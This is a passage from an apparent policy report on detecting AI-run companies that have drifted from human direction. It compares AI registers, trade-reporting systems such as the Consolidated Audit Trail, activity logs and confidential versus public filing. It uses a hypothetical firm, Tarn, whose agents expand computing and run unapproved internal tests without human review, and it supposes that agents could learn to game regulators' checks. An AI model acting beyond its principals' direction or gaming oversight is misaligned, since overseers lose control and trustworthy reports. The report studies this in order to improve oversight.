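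That condition matters for drift because whether the system is high-risk can depend on the customer's staff continuing to review its output. They do this in the customer's office, where the provider can't see them, so if they stop, the provider has no reason to change its entry.

The Commission wanted to stop requiring registration of systems that their providers consider not high-risk, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament and the member states kept the requirement but shortened the form. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but deletes the fields for the countries where the system is in use and for a short summary of why the provider considers it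 not high-risk.

An entry will still name the exemption, but that tells readers little. The provider must keep a written assessment, which national authorities can request but journalists and trade unions can't. The summary would have given journalists and trade unions something to dispute. Omitting it also saves providers little work, since they have to write down their reasons anyway.

### When the database will have entries

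The Omnibus moved the start date for listed uses to 2 December 2027 by postponing the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no changes to the articles on registration and the database. This makes little difference in practice, because nobody has to register a high-risk system until those definitions apply. The Commission was still working out which systems are high-risk in July 2026, when it issued the draft guidelines that Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes.

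In December 2026 it was unclear whether the Commission had a working database. Compulsory entries were not due for another year, so there was not yet any compliance to measure.

The database will have gaps from the beginning because the rules exempt systems already in use on the start date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private employer that installs hiring software in November 2027 could use it for years without the provider ever registering it.

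Some harmful automation may never count as AI. Blycha and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme as a documented case of large-scale harm from automated decisions. The government averaged welfare recipients' yearly income to calculate debts that many of them did not owe, and it had removed many of the staff checks. The European definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A fixed calculation like Robodebt's would probably fall outside it, even though it reduced human review in the same way an AI system could.

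### Accurate entries for an office that has stopped reviewing

Suppose a benefits office in the EU uses five high-risk systems, which sort applications, check documents, score the risk of fraud, draft decisions and handle complaints. A caseworker approves each decision. The office's 20 caseworkers each work 160 hours a month and together decide 30,000 cases a month, so they have an average of 6.4 minutes for each case. If 15 caseworkers leave and the office does not replace them, the remaining five have 1.6 minutes for each case at the same caseload.

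All five entries could remain accurate because the software has not changed, even though the office is close to being AI-run. A public body has to register its uses in the European database, so a researcher could find all five by searching for the office's name. The database would show less about a private insurer with the same five systems, because it would not list the insurer as their user.

Both registers require filers to keep their information current, but the definition of a change is too narrow to help here. Osborne Clarke's text defines a "substantial modification" under the AI Act as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Staff leaving or ceasing to read does not modify a system, and a change in how Tarn's agents used their machines would not have changed the agents' software.

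The Chinese figures suggest that filers seldom report changes. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, one existing generative AI filing changed in September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were on the list. At that rate, about one service in 185 would change its filing in a year, though two months is a short period and the rate may vary. China's leading developers improve their models far more often than that, so most improvements either do not affect the filed details or go unreported. As an example of what counts as a change, Apple's AI service completed one in November to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

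Entries by the deploying organization would give regulators more information than stricter updates from providers, because the deployer knows who reviews what. A European public body's assessment of effects on basic rights must describe how people will oversee the system, and a summary goes into the database. But the assessment describes a plan made before the system is first used. If the benefits office had to report every year how many decisions the systems handled, how many staff reviewed them, and how many decisions the staff changed, its reports would show much more, including the drop from 20 caseworkers to 5.

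Extending that duty to private deployers would cover the insurer but not Tarn, since ordinary purchasing is not on the high-risk list. An entry that covered Tarn would have to begin with the organization and list every system that spends its money or signs its contracts. Registries of AI agents, such as the one Blycha and colleagues propose, might supply part of that list.

### A British register that asks about human review

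The United Kingdom already has a form that collects nearly the right information. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body publishes a record of each significant algorithmic tool it uses. Each record covers how the tool fits into a decision, how often staff use it, and what people decide or review themselves.

The government struggled to get departments to fill it in. It made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but in late November the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since February. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 32 of 87 public bodies had already said they were using AI, mostly for one or two purposes each.

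These numbers can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because some of the tools in the survey would not need a record and some of the records came from bodies outside central government. Even so, the standard's scope does not easily explain why months passed without a new record from a department. The duty is government policy, not a statute, and carries no fine. Ministries that answer to Parliament were slow to describe their own software, so companies would probably not describe theirs without a legal penalty.

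### The case for a list to start from

Sheehan and Du defend the Chinese registry despite its thin entries. They argue that officials previously "didn't know what they didn't know", and that a basic outline of the most influential algorithms shows them the gaps in their knowledge and gives them a basis for demanding more. They compare the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet, which outsiders often called futile and which the government tightened as it learned.

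Later events partly support this, since filings let officials count things they could not count before. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* divides the city's 201 registered models into 92 that companies developed independently and 109 that they adapted from models already on the register. If a widely used base model had a dangerous fault, officials would at least know that more than half of the city's registered models might share it.

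The registers have also become an enforcement tool. The regulator's 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI included a search for unfiled models. Mondaq reports that platforms directed by Shanghai's regulator had taken down more than 2,700 offending AI agents by June of that year. According to a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, the first phase of a similar campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 products. That is over six times the number of entries on the two generative AI lists, but the campaign also targeted other violations, so the total doesn't show how many products were missing from the lists.

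This is decent evidence that a register helps officials remove products that lack a filing or break content rules. It is weaker evidence that a register helps them find drift, because nobody has reported a case in which an entry led investigators to an organization that its humans had stopped directing. An entry could still shorten an investigation that began with a complaint. Someone investigating the benefits office would find its five systems and their providers named in the European database, and could then ask for the systems' logs, which might show how quickly staff approved each decision. But the Act requires an office to keep those logs for only six months, a third of the time over which Tarn drifted.

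## Does continuous machine-readable reporting work better than periodic filings?

An entry in an AI register describes a system once, but the system may then make thousands of decisions that nobody reports. Since the 2008 crisis, financial regulators have instead had firms send a standard electronic message about each trade, and in the American stock market about each step in handling an order, usually by the next working day. The two largest systems are the repositories for swaps and the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) for American stocks and options. Regulators built both to trace risk and misconduct in markets, not to find out whether humans direct a firm.

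### One swap, two reports

Swaps can depend on interest rates or on whether a borrower defaults, as well as on share prices. Before 2008, banks arranged most swaps privately, and no regulator had a full list. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some estimates of the payouts on default swaps covering its debt reached $400 billion. Only about $5 billion changed hands when those contracts settled in October, because most dealers had both bought and sold these swaps. In 2009, the G20 governments agreed to make firms report such contracts to central databases. The American databases, called swap data repositories, began receiving reports at the end of 2012, and the European Union's reporting requirement took effect in February 2014.

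A report on a simple interest-rate swap gives the parties, the amount, the currency, the two rates, the start and end dates and the time of the deal. Later messages update its value or record that it has ended. Since 2024 the European format has had 203 fields. Three codes let software compare the reports:

- a legal entity identifier of 20 characters for each party;
- a product identifier of 12 characters for the kind of contract;
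- a transaction identifier of up to 52 characters, which belongs to one trade and appears in both parties' reports.

In the EU, both parties to a swap must generally report it. Repositories first pair reports that have the same transaction identifier and parties, then compare the other fields. If a bank reports a $50 million swap and the fund on the other side reports €50 million, the reports pair but don't match, and the firms have to find out which is wrong. In the United States, only one party, usually the dealer, reports. This is cheaper, but there is no second report to compare with the dealer's. Dealers must compare the repository's record with their own books every 30 days, which can reveal errors in transmission but not errors in the books themselves.

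### Following an order through the market

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, temporarily erasing nearly $1 trillion in value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Investigators had great difficulty working out what had happened, and their joint report took nearly five months. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), which adopted a new reporting system, says staff could not accurately rebuild the lists of waiting orders from existing records. The records that brokers supplied on request covered only completed trades, usually without the time of day, and one customer could appear under different names at different brokers. Reconstructing a single day's trading in one stock could take hundreds of requests.

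The CAT also covers orders that never become trades. Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 10,000 shares. Broker A sends 6,000 to an exchange and 4,000 to Broker B, which buys 3,000 and cancels the rest. Each firm reports its own steps under its own order numbers, including the number it used when passing the order on. FINRA CAT, a subsidiary of the brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA, uses these numbers to link the reports into a chain. If Broker A reports sending 4,000 shares to Broker B and Broker B reports nothing, the chain has a visible break.

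"Continuous" reporting still involves delays. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day and have until the third day to correct errors, and regulators get the corrected, linked data by the sixth. The SEC first proposed reporting in real time. An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* calculated that live monitoring would have given more than a minute's warning before the worst of the crash in some stocks. FINRA replied that live data is less reliable than corrected data, and the SEC settled for next-morning reporting. FINRA's argument is stronger for drift. Tarn drifted over eighteen months, so a week's delay would have mattered much less than the detail in the data and the links between events.

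The exchanges did not declare the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) complete until July 2024, fourteen years after the flash crash. It still excludes stock-index futures, although the official investigation found that a large sale of them helped start the crash.

### Errors, fines and results

Matching reports against each other has produced fairly good evidence about data quality, because it reveals missing or contradictory reports. The American figures below are for OATS, the audit trail that FINRA ran before the CAT. The European figures are from a 2021 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

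| System | Problem | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| OATS, winter 2011–12 | Brokers' data rejected for errors | 0.1% |
| OATS, winter 2011–12 | Daily events that firms' reports could not reconcile | 0.5% |
| OATS, winter 2011–12 | Data on exchange orders that did not link to the exchange's data | 2% |
| EU repositories, 2020 | Daily submissions that arrived late | 7% |
| EU repositories, 2020 | Open contracts without a paired report | 47% |

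The SEC notes that the first two OATS rates were more than twice as high over a longer period of 26 months. The European figure of 47 percent is much worse, but it counts open contracts rather than a day's events, and one wrong identifier can leave a contract unpaired for years. It also predates the 2024 format. A system in which only one side reports could contain just as many errors without producing any such figure.

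Large firms with big compliance departments have made very large reporting errors. In 2017 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Merrill Lynch International £34.5 million for failing to report 68.5 million derivatives trades. In 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American swaps, fined Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America a combined $53 million, largely for faulty swap reports. In 2024 FINRA fined Citadel Securities $1 million for misreporting tens of billions of order events to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Most such cases involve bad software and weak checks, not concealment, so a small company whose AI agents write the reports would probably make similar mistakes.

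Early swap data was nearly useless. In March 2013 CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia complained that staff couldn't find the "London Whale" in the data, even though that JPMorgan trading position had lost about $6 billion the year before. Later data was better, and Bank of England researchers used it to study the currency market after Switzerland suddenly let the franc rise in 2015. They found that trading became harder and more fragmented. ESMA used European reports to reconstruct how Archegos built up its positions, but only after the firm had collapsed.

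The CAT's published successes are also mostly reconstructions of past events. In *Statement On CAT Funding*, Gensler (2023), then SEC chairman, credits the data with helping staff study insider trading and the 2021 surge in GameStop shares. CNA adds that the SEC cited CAT data in a case over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which traders profit from advance knowledge of someone else's orders. Exchanges use the CAT for routine surveillance too, but its effect there is harder to judge because nobody publishes how many schemes it misses.

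### The fight over the audit trail

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives the size and cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Planners expected 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 610 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. Cheaper storage and looser processing deadlines helped reduce the 2026 budget to about $156 million, roughly a dollar per million events at the 2024 volume. Brokers' reporting costs are extra and much larger. In 2016 the SEC expected the whole industry to spend about $1.7 billion a year.

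Privacy was the other main complaint. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, warned that the database would contain personal information on every retail brokerage customer in America. The American Securities Association, which has sued over the CAT's funding, quoted two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, comparing the database to something from "a dystopian surveillance state". A breach is a realistic worry, since hackers broke into the SEC's filing system in 2016 and traded on unpublished company results.

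The SEC dropped the requirement for Social Security numbers in 2020 and for Americans' names, addresses and years of birth in February 2025. In January 2026 it extended the change to foreigners and companies and allowed exchanges to delete the old data. Brokers now scramble a customer's tax number before sending it, and a separate system scrambles it again to produce a code. Regulators can follow one code across many brokers but must ask a broker for the customer's name, which may take ten business days. This removes most of the data an identity thief would want while keeping most of what an investigator needs. The codes work less well for foreigners, who may get several if they show different identity documents to different brokers.

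Opponents have also sued in Texas, where a class action claims that the CAT exceeds the SEC's powers and violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. In February 2026 the judge agreed to keep the case on hold until July. The Eleventh Circuit (2025) struck down as arbitrary the SEC's 2023 plan for sharing the CAT's costs, which let exchanges pass their whole share to brokers. The ruling left the CAT itself intact, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) explains. Exchanges kept the CAT running on reserve funds until the SEC approved a new plan in March 2026. The new plan splits the cost equally among exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers, and bars exchanges from directly passing on their third. Opponents challenged it within days.

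On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and fund it from congressional appropriations. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that firms would report substantially the same information. Investors would probably still pay, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which tend to pass them on to customers. In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027. The administration therefore chose to keep a far more detailed system than the ownership filings it had ended for American companies. It probably helped that regulators could point to cases in which they had used the CAT, and dropping the names removed much of the political objection.

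### Which events have a second witness

A trade is unusually easy to check. Both parties know that it happened, agree on the price, and lose money if their records are wrong. Most of what an AI agent decides has no other party. When Tarn's agents put idle machines to work on tests, or chose the word "optimization", nobody outside the company had a record to compare. Four kinds of event come closer to a trade:

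| Event | Source of the second report | What a match would confirm | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Bank | Amount, time and recipient | Who decided on it |
| Contract | The other party | Terms and date | Whether a human read it |
| Cloud purchase | Cloud provider | Capacity added and total rented | What the machines do |
| Grant of authority to an agent | Bank or provider that accepts it | Start date and limits | Whether the person who granted it understood it |

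Tax collection offers good evidence that a second report improves honesty. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that, for 2014 to 2016, people misreported about 55 percent of income on which it had little or no information from others, but only 6 percent of income that payers reported in detail. Some of that gap arises because a street trader, for example, has more chances to hide income than a pensioner. Some second reports on companies already exist too. Italy has required most businesses to send their invoices through a government system since 2019, so its tax authority receives a seller's record of many purchases that an agent might make.

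### One message, field by field

Suppose Tarn had to report its ninth-month cloud purchase. The quantities here are invented.

| Field | Tarn's entry | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | A code shared by both reports | Cloud provider |
| Time | 4 September, 02:17:09 | Cloud provider |
| Parties | Legal entity identifiers of Tarn and the provider | Cloud provider |
| Type | Increase in rented capacity | Cloud provider |
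| Size | 200 more chips, 900 in total | Cloud provider |
| Permission used | Number of the grant that let the agent buy | Cloud provider, if it checks permissions |
| Source of the permission | Owner, nine months earlier | Owner, by telephone |
| Decision-maker | AI agent | Nobody outside Tarn |
| Human review | None | Nobody outside Tarn |
| Purpose | Customers' work | Nobody outside Tarn |

The running total makes it harder to hide growth by splitting it into many small orders. But matching works best on the commercial facts at the top of the table and fails for the entries about human direction at the bottom. The last entry could be true and still mislead. The agents rented the chips for customers' work, but they needed them only because the tests had displaced that work from Tarn's own site.

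European securities law already requires trade reports to include a field like "decision-maker". Since 2018, investment firms have had to identify in each report the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision and for executing the trade. If a person and an algorithm both took part in the execution, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. A company that wanted to appear human-run could choose criteria that favor naming a person, and the other party to the trade would have no way to object.

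Linking the messages would help more than adding fields. An investigator could then trace each purchase back through a chain of permissions to a person, as in the A-corp registry, and software could calculate how long ago a human last appeared in the chain. At Tarn, that gap would have been nine months in September and eighteen by the end, while spending on the cloud account rose. Like the date of an owner's last instructions, the gap would prove nothing by itself, but it could help an examiner decide whom to call first.

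The permission number also prevents a problem that the SEC found in older stock-market records, which identified the broker but not the customer. When surveillance software mixed many customers' orders together, it flagged innocent patterns and missed suspicious ones. If Tarn's messages identified only the company, growth in one agent's purchases could go unnoticed among thousands of routine payments.

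The tests on Tarn's own machines would still produce no message. The CAT records cancelled orders, and a similar rule might partly fix this because the agents eventually turned customers away. If Tarn had to report refused and discontinued orders, and customers could report them too, a regulator would see a company renting more computing while doing less business.

Agreeing on what counts as one approval would be much harder than handling the volume of data, because companies don't divide up decisions in the standard way that markets divide up trades. If each of Tarn's 10,000 monthly approvals produced ten messages, it would send 1.2 million a year, and a million companies like it would send 1.2 trillion, less than 1 percent of the CAT's events in 2024. Privacy objections would also return, since payments reveal suppliers, salaries and customers. When the Eleventh Circuit upheld ownership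 filings, it stressed how limited the filings were, and a record of every payment would be hard to defend on that ground.

### Keeping logs instead of sending them

A lighter duty would require companies to keep records and hand them over only when an official asks. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, considers three ways to learn who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. A log records some of an agent's inputs and outputs, such as its instructions and the tools it called. The paper suggests keeping more detailed logs for riskier agents, so an agent that can move large sums would leave a fuller record than one that books meetings.

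The proposal also addresses who should keep the records. If a company runs its agents through a large AI provider, the provider can log what they do. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid that, but its agents may still need rented computing, payment services or other tools, and those suppliers can keep logs or require logs as a condition of service. The proposal acknowledges that this arrangement would let a few large suppliers learn a great deal about their customers and gain power over them.

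For decisions with no counterparty, such as Tarn's choice to start the tests, a log is probably the only record an outsider could get. It is useful only if the agents can't edit it, so someone else has to store it, or at least hold a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. The log also has to be kept long enough for investigators to use it. Exchanges may delete CAT data after three years. If Tarn's log had been kept that long, an investigator who reached Tarn in the eighteenth month could still have learned which agent first put the idle machines to work, and with whose permission.

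## Should filings go to regulators in confidence or to the public?

Legislators have made very different choices about who may read the filings described so far. Anyone can search Britain's ownership register, only authorized users could search the American one, and the public can't see what large electricity customers in Texas tell their utilities. No law yet requires ordinary companies to report how much authority their AI systems hold, so legislators could still make those reports public, keep them confidential, or combine the two approaches.

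### What filers have to lose

A company's figures can be valuable to its rivals. If Tarn disclosed that half its site was running internal tests, competitors would know it was short of capacity and could approach its customers. A developer that published how it divided its computing between training and experiments might reveal when its next model was due.

Publishing some details would also help criminals. A public list of what a company's agents may buy without approval would show a fraudster which invoices no human will check. A public payment log would reveal salaries, and publishing an owner's name can attract harassment. Keeping filings in a confidential database reduces these risks, but hackers can still break into a regulator's systems.

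Making the filings public may also make them worse. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Similarly, a company that had to publish its catch rates would have a stronger incentive to plant easy errors.

### What pilots report in confidence

Aviation has the best evidence that people will admit mistakes in confidence. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power over them,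 began collecting the reports in 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details before removing the reporter's name. If the FAA later finds a violation, it generally imposes no penalty on someone who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The system has collected roughly two million reports, and received about 100,000 a year before the pandemic. At least two analysts read each report. They alert the FAA and others to hazards such as a confusing chart, and put a searchable collection of reports online without the names.

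These numbers show that many people will report their mistakes, but not what share of mistakes they report. They also don't show how much of the response is due to confidentiality, because reporters are protected from penalties too and send their reports to an independent recipient. California's SB 53 keeps developers' incident reports confidential but offers no similar waiver of penalties, and the state that receives the reports can also sue. A system like this would not have helped at Tarn, where nobody had noticed anything to report.

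Regulators don't always act on the reports they receive, even when there are many. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that airliners and helicopters near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 390 times a month. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data before the collision but had not acted on the pattern.

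### What outsiders find in public records

Outsiders have found patterns that the officials running a register missed or ignored. *The Companies We Keep*, Global Witness's 2018 analysis of Britain's open ownership data, found more than 4,000 owners listed as under two years old, five people who together controlled more than 6,000 companies, and hundreds of companies that appeared to own themselves through a circle of other companies. The last two patterns could also help an investigator find AI-run companies.

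Three years later, the newspaper *Le Monde* and its partners copied Luxembourg's entire public register. The official website let users search by company but not by owner, so the journalists rebuilt the data to make it searchable by owner. They found companies linked to organized crime.

Britain's registrar had little power to question what companies filed until Parliament changed the law in 2023, five years after the Global Witness report. Publicity probably helped persuade Parliament, but false entries stayed on the register in the meantime.

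Publication can also change what filers do. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, which anyone can read. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

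But some of the reported cuts may not have happened. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the inventory with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measured concentrations. A company that wants to look cleaner can reduce its emissions or change its estimates, and an outsider who has only the filing can't tell which it did.

Drinking water is a better comparison, because a 1998 American rule treated suppliers differently by size. Those serving more than 10,000 people had to mail customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations, while smaller suppliers could make their reports available less directly. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that the rule led the larger ones to reduce their violations by 30 to 44 percent. It therefore seems to have mattered that the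 information was sent to people who had a reason to care. For Tarn, the nearest equivalent would be a notice to its customers, who already knew that the company was turning work away and might have wondered why half its site was busy with something else.

### The European Union closes its ownership registers

In 2018 the European Union required member states to let anyone see at least a company owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and interest in the company. An owner identified only as WM and a company called Sovim challenged the rule in Luxembourg, arguing that publication exposed owners to risks such as fraud and kidnapping.

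On 22 November 2022, the EU Court of Justice struck down the rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners. It held that the rule seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and that the interference was neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. An unlimited number of people could read, copy and keep the entries. The Commission had argued that "legitimate interest", the test for access before 2018, was hard to define, but the judges did not think this justified opening the registers to everyone. They added that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering do have such an interest.

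Luxembourg took its register offline that day, and several other countries soon restricted theirs. A 2024 directive set common rules for access. Journalists, researchers, campaign groups and people about to do business with a company can apply, and should normally get an answer within 12 working days. If an owner asks who has looked at their data, the register must not identify a journalist. Member states had until July 2026 to apply most of these rules.

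Authorities kept their access, and so did banks checking their customers. Outside investigators could no longer follow a lead immediately or, in most countries, copy a whole register. *Le Monde*'s project depended on copying everything first and deciding what to search for afterwards. An applicant who must explain an interest in a particular company has to suspect it already, which is a serious obstacle to finding an AI-run company with ordinary papers.

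The ruling concerned personal data, such as an owner's date of birth, so it does not prevent Europe from publishing figures about companies' AI systems, such as their catch rates. A European law that published the name of the one human who can halt a company's agents would probably face a similar challenge, because that name is personal data.

### Who can read the AI filings

American legislators have mostly chosen to publish developers' general policies and keep reports about particular events confidential. The table compares two state laws, a federal proposal and the Texas electricity rules.

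| Scheme | The public | Government | Other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions; yearly anonymized figures on incidents | Emergency Services staff with a need to know read summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports may go to other state and federal bodies | None specified |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents, plus a list of registered developers | Authorized staff in the new office; they may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies | None specified |
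| ARI proposal | Safety frameworks, a yearly aggregate, and summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight | The regulator reads the full automation filings | Accredited examiners the regulator hires to investigate a filing |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | No customer-specific details | State utility commission and grid operator | The customer's utility |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. It does not have to send the full text to the state, so officials may see only the redacted version available to the public unless they open an investigation. New York's original bill would have given the Attorney General access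 to the unredacted version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Under an earlier version of the California bill, the public would have learned more about the risks of developers' internal use of AI, which developers now summarize for the state in confidence. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of internal-use assessments from public disclosure among the late amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The stated reason for secrecy is that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses, but a poor one for withholding how many summaries arrived and whether anybody replied to them.

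When few companies file, anonymized totals protect them less than they appear to. Suppose California reports three incidents and only five developers had to file. A developer that reported two of them knows that one of its four rivals reported the third, and a news story may reveal which one. Officials can prevent this by making the summary vaguer, but that makes it less useful to everyone else.

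New York's law gives officials more freedom to share filings than California's does. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the office that receives the filings can pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's sharing provision mentions only incident and whistleblower reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York send confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Several offices would then read each report, so it would matter less if one of them failed to understand it.

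New York can also widen publication without a new law. The office may consider rules that require developers to publish more, including information after an incident, or to send the office their safety frameworks. Privately held developers must list everyone who has held a stake of at least 5 percent in the past five years. The office must publish the developers' names but not their contact details, and the bill does not specify whether it will publish the owners' names.

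ARI would divide the automation filings by subject. Developers would have to publish summaries only of the information about safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. This division makes sense for detecting drift, because outsiders would learn much more about human direction from the share of autonomous work that a human examined than from the exact amount of computing behind that work. The share would also be less helpful to a competitor.

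Texas goes furthest in protecting filers. The Texas Legislature's bill lets customers anonymize the similar requests they disclose, so the utility may not learn which other request is the duplicate. This hides the information from the officials who need it, as well as from competitors.

### When the filer's software reads the rules

People have long studied disclosure rules to learn what regulators check. AI agents can read every published rule, filing and enforcement decision with little effort, and they may also prepare the company's own filing. Even without a hostile aim, an agent told to keep the company compliant may learn to produce whatever figures have satisfied examiners before, while the work behind them changes.

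Secrecy offers only limited protection against this. A legislature can't fairly punish companies for breaking a rule they were not allowed to read, and agents that fill in a confidential form will see its questions anyway. But regulators can keep their methods of choosing and checking companies confidential. The American tax authority, for example, keeps secret the formulas that help it select returns for audit, even though the tax code is public. A regulator of AI-run companies could likewise publish its questions and general findings but keep the inspection schedule, the planted errors and the choice of supplier records to itself.

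The opposite danger is that a regulator receiving filings in confidence stops doing its job and nobody finds out. The Justice Department's inspectors could measure late foreign-agent filings because the department had kept a dated public file, and Congress had asked them to look. If an AI office received 1,000 reports and reported no problems, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had read all of them or only 50. This is probably the greater risk in the early years, because new offices tend to be short of staff and nobody yet knows what a suspicious filing looks like. It is also harder to fix, since a regulator can replace a check that filers have learned to pass but can't easily recover from years of unnoticed neglect.

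The regulator could address much of this danger without exposing its methods by publishing figures about its own work. It could report how many filings it received, how many a person read, how many it compared with supplier records, and how long it took to follow up on discrepancies. Agents would learn very little from these figures about how to pass the next inspection.

### Tiered access and a trial of it

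Under tiered access, different readers see different amounts of the same filing. The aviation system works roughly this way, since NASA sees the reporter's name and the public sees the story without it. Kolt and colleagues would add tiers within government, so that only some agencies receive details of a dangerous capability. For a company like Tarn, the tiers might be these:

| Reader | What they could see | Condition |
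|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Company name, filing date and broad ranges, such as "more than a quarter of computing used internally" | None |
| Approved journalists and researchers | Exact figures for all companies over several years, with codes in place of names | Use on a secure system |
| Auditors and other regulators | Exact figures with the company's name | A stated purpose |
| The receiving regulator | Logs, supplier records and human contacts | A permanent record of each access |

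Approved researchers could compare thousands of companies, as *Le Monde* did, and ask the regulator to look into an unusual one. But replacing Tarn's name with a code would hardly disguise it, because few companies have an 80-megawatt site and two officers. The regulator might have to give ranges for the most distinctive figures, or the law might have to ban researchers from identifying companies. A regulator that dislikes criticism also should not be the only one to decide who counts as a journalist.

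A trial could assign companies at random to confidential filing, tiered access or full publication. The regulator would tell each company who could read its filing, then check a sample of filings against bank and cloud records for omissions. If 20 percent of confidential filings omitted something important, the trial would need about 290 companies in each group, or 870 in all, to detect a rise to 30 percent under publication with the same reliability as the proposed repeat of the shell-company experiment.

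Besides omissions, the trial would need to record how many errors outsiders found that the regulator had missed, how long each took to find, and whether companies lost customers or were attacked because of what readers learned. Inspectors could run the same planted-error test in all three groups to measure whether publicity improved human direction as well as the paperwork. They could keep each company's results confidential until the end of the trial, since companies whose results were public would have an extra reason to prepare for the test.

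The regulator could separately test the effect of publishing its methods. It might choose half its checks at random, describe them in its annual report, and keep the rest confidential. If companies then improved only on the described checks, they or their agents would probably have learned those checks without improving much else.

There are far too few frontier developers for a trial of this size, so it would have to use ordinary companies, and its results might not apply to a laboratory whose every filing attracts reporters and competitors. The trial would also have to run for at least two years, because a company that drifted as slowly as Tarn did could look normal for most of the first year.
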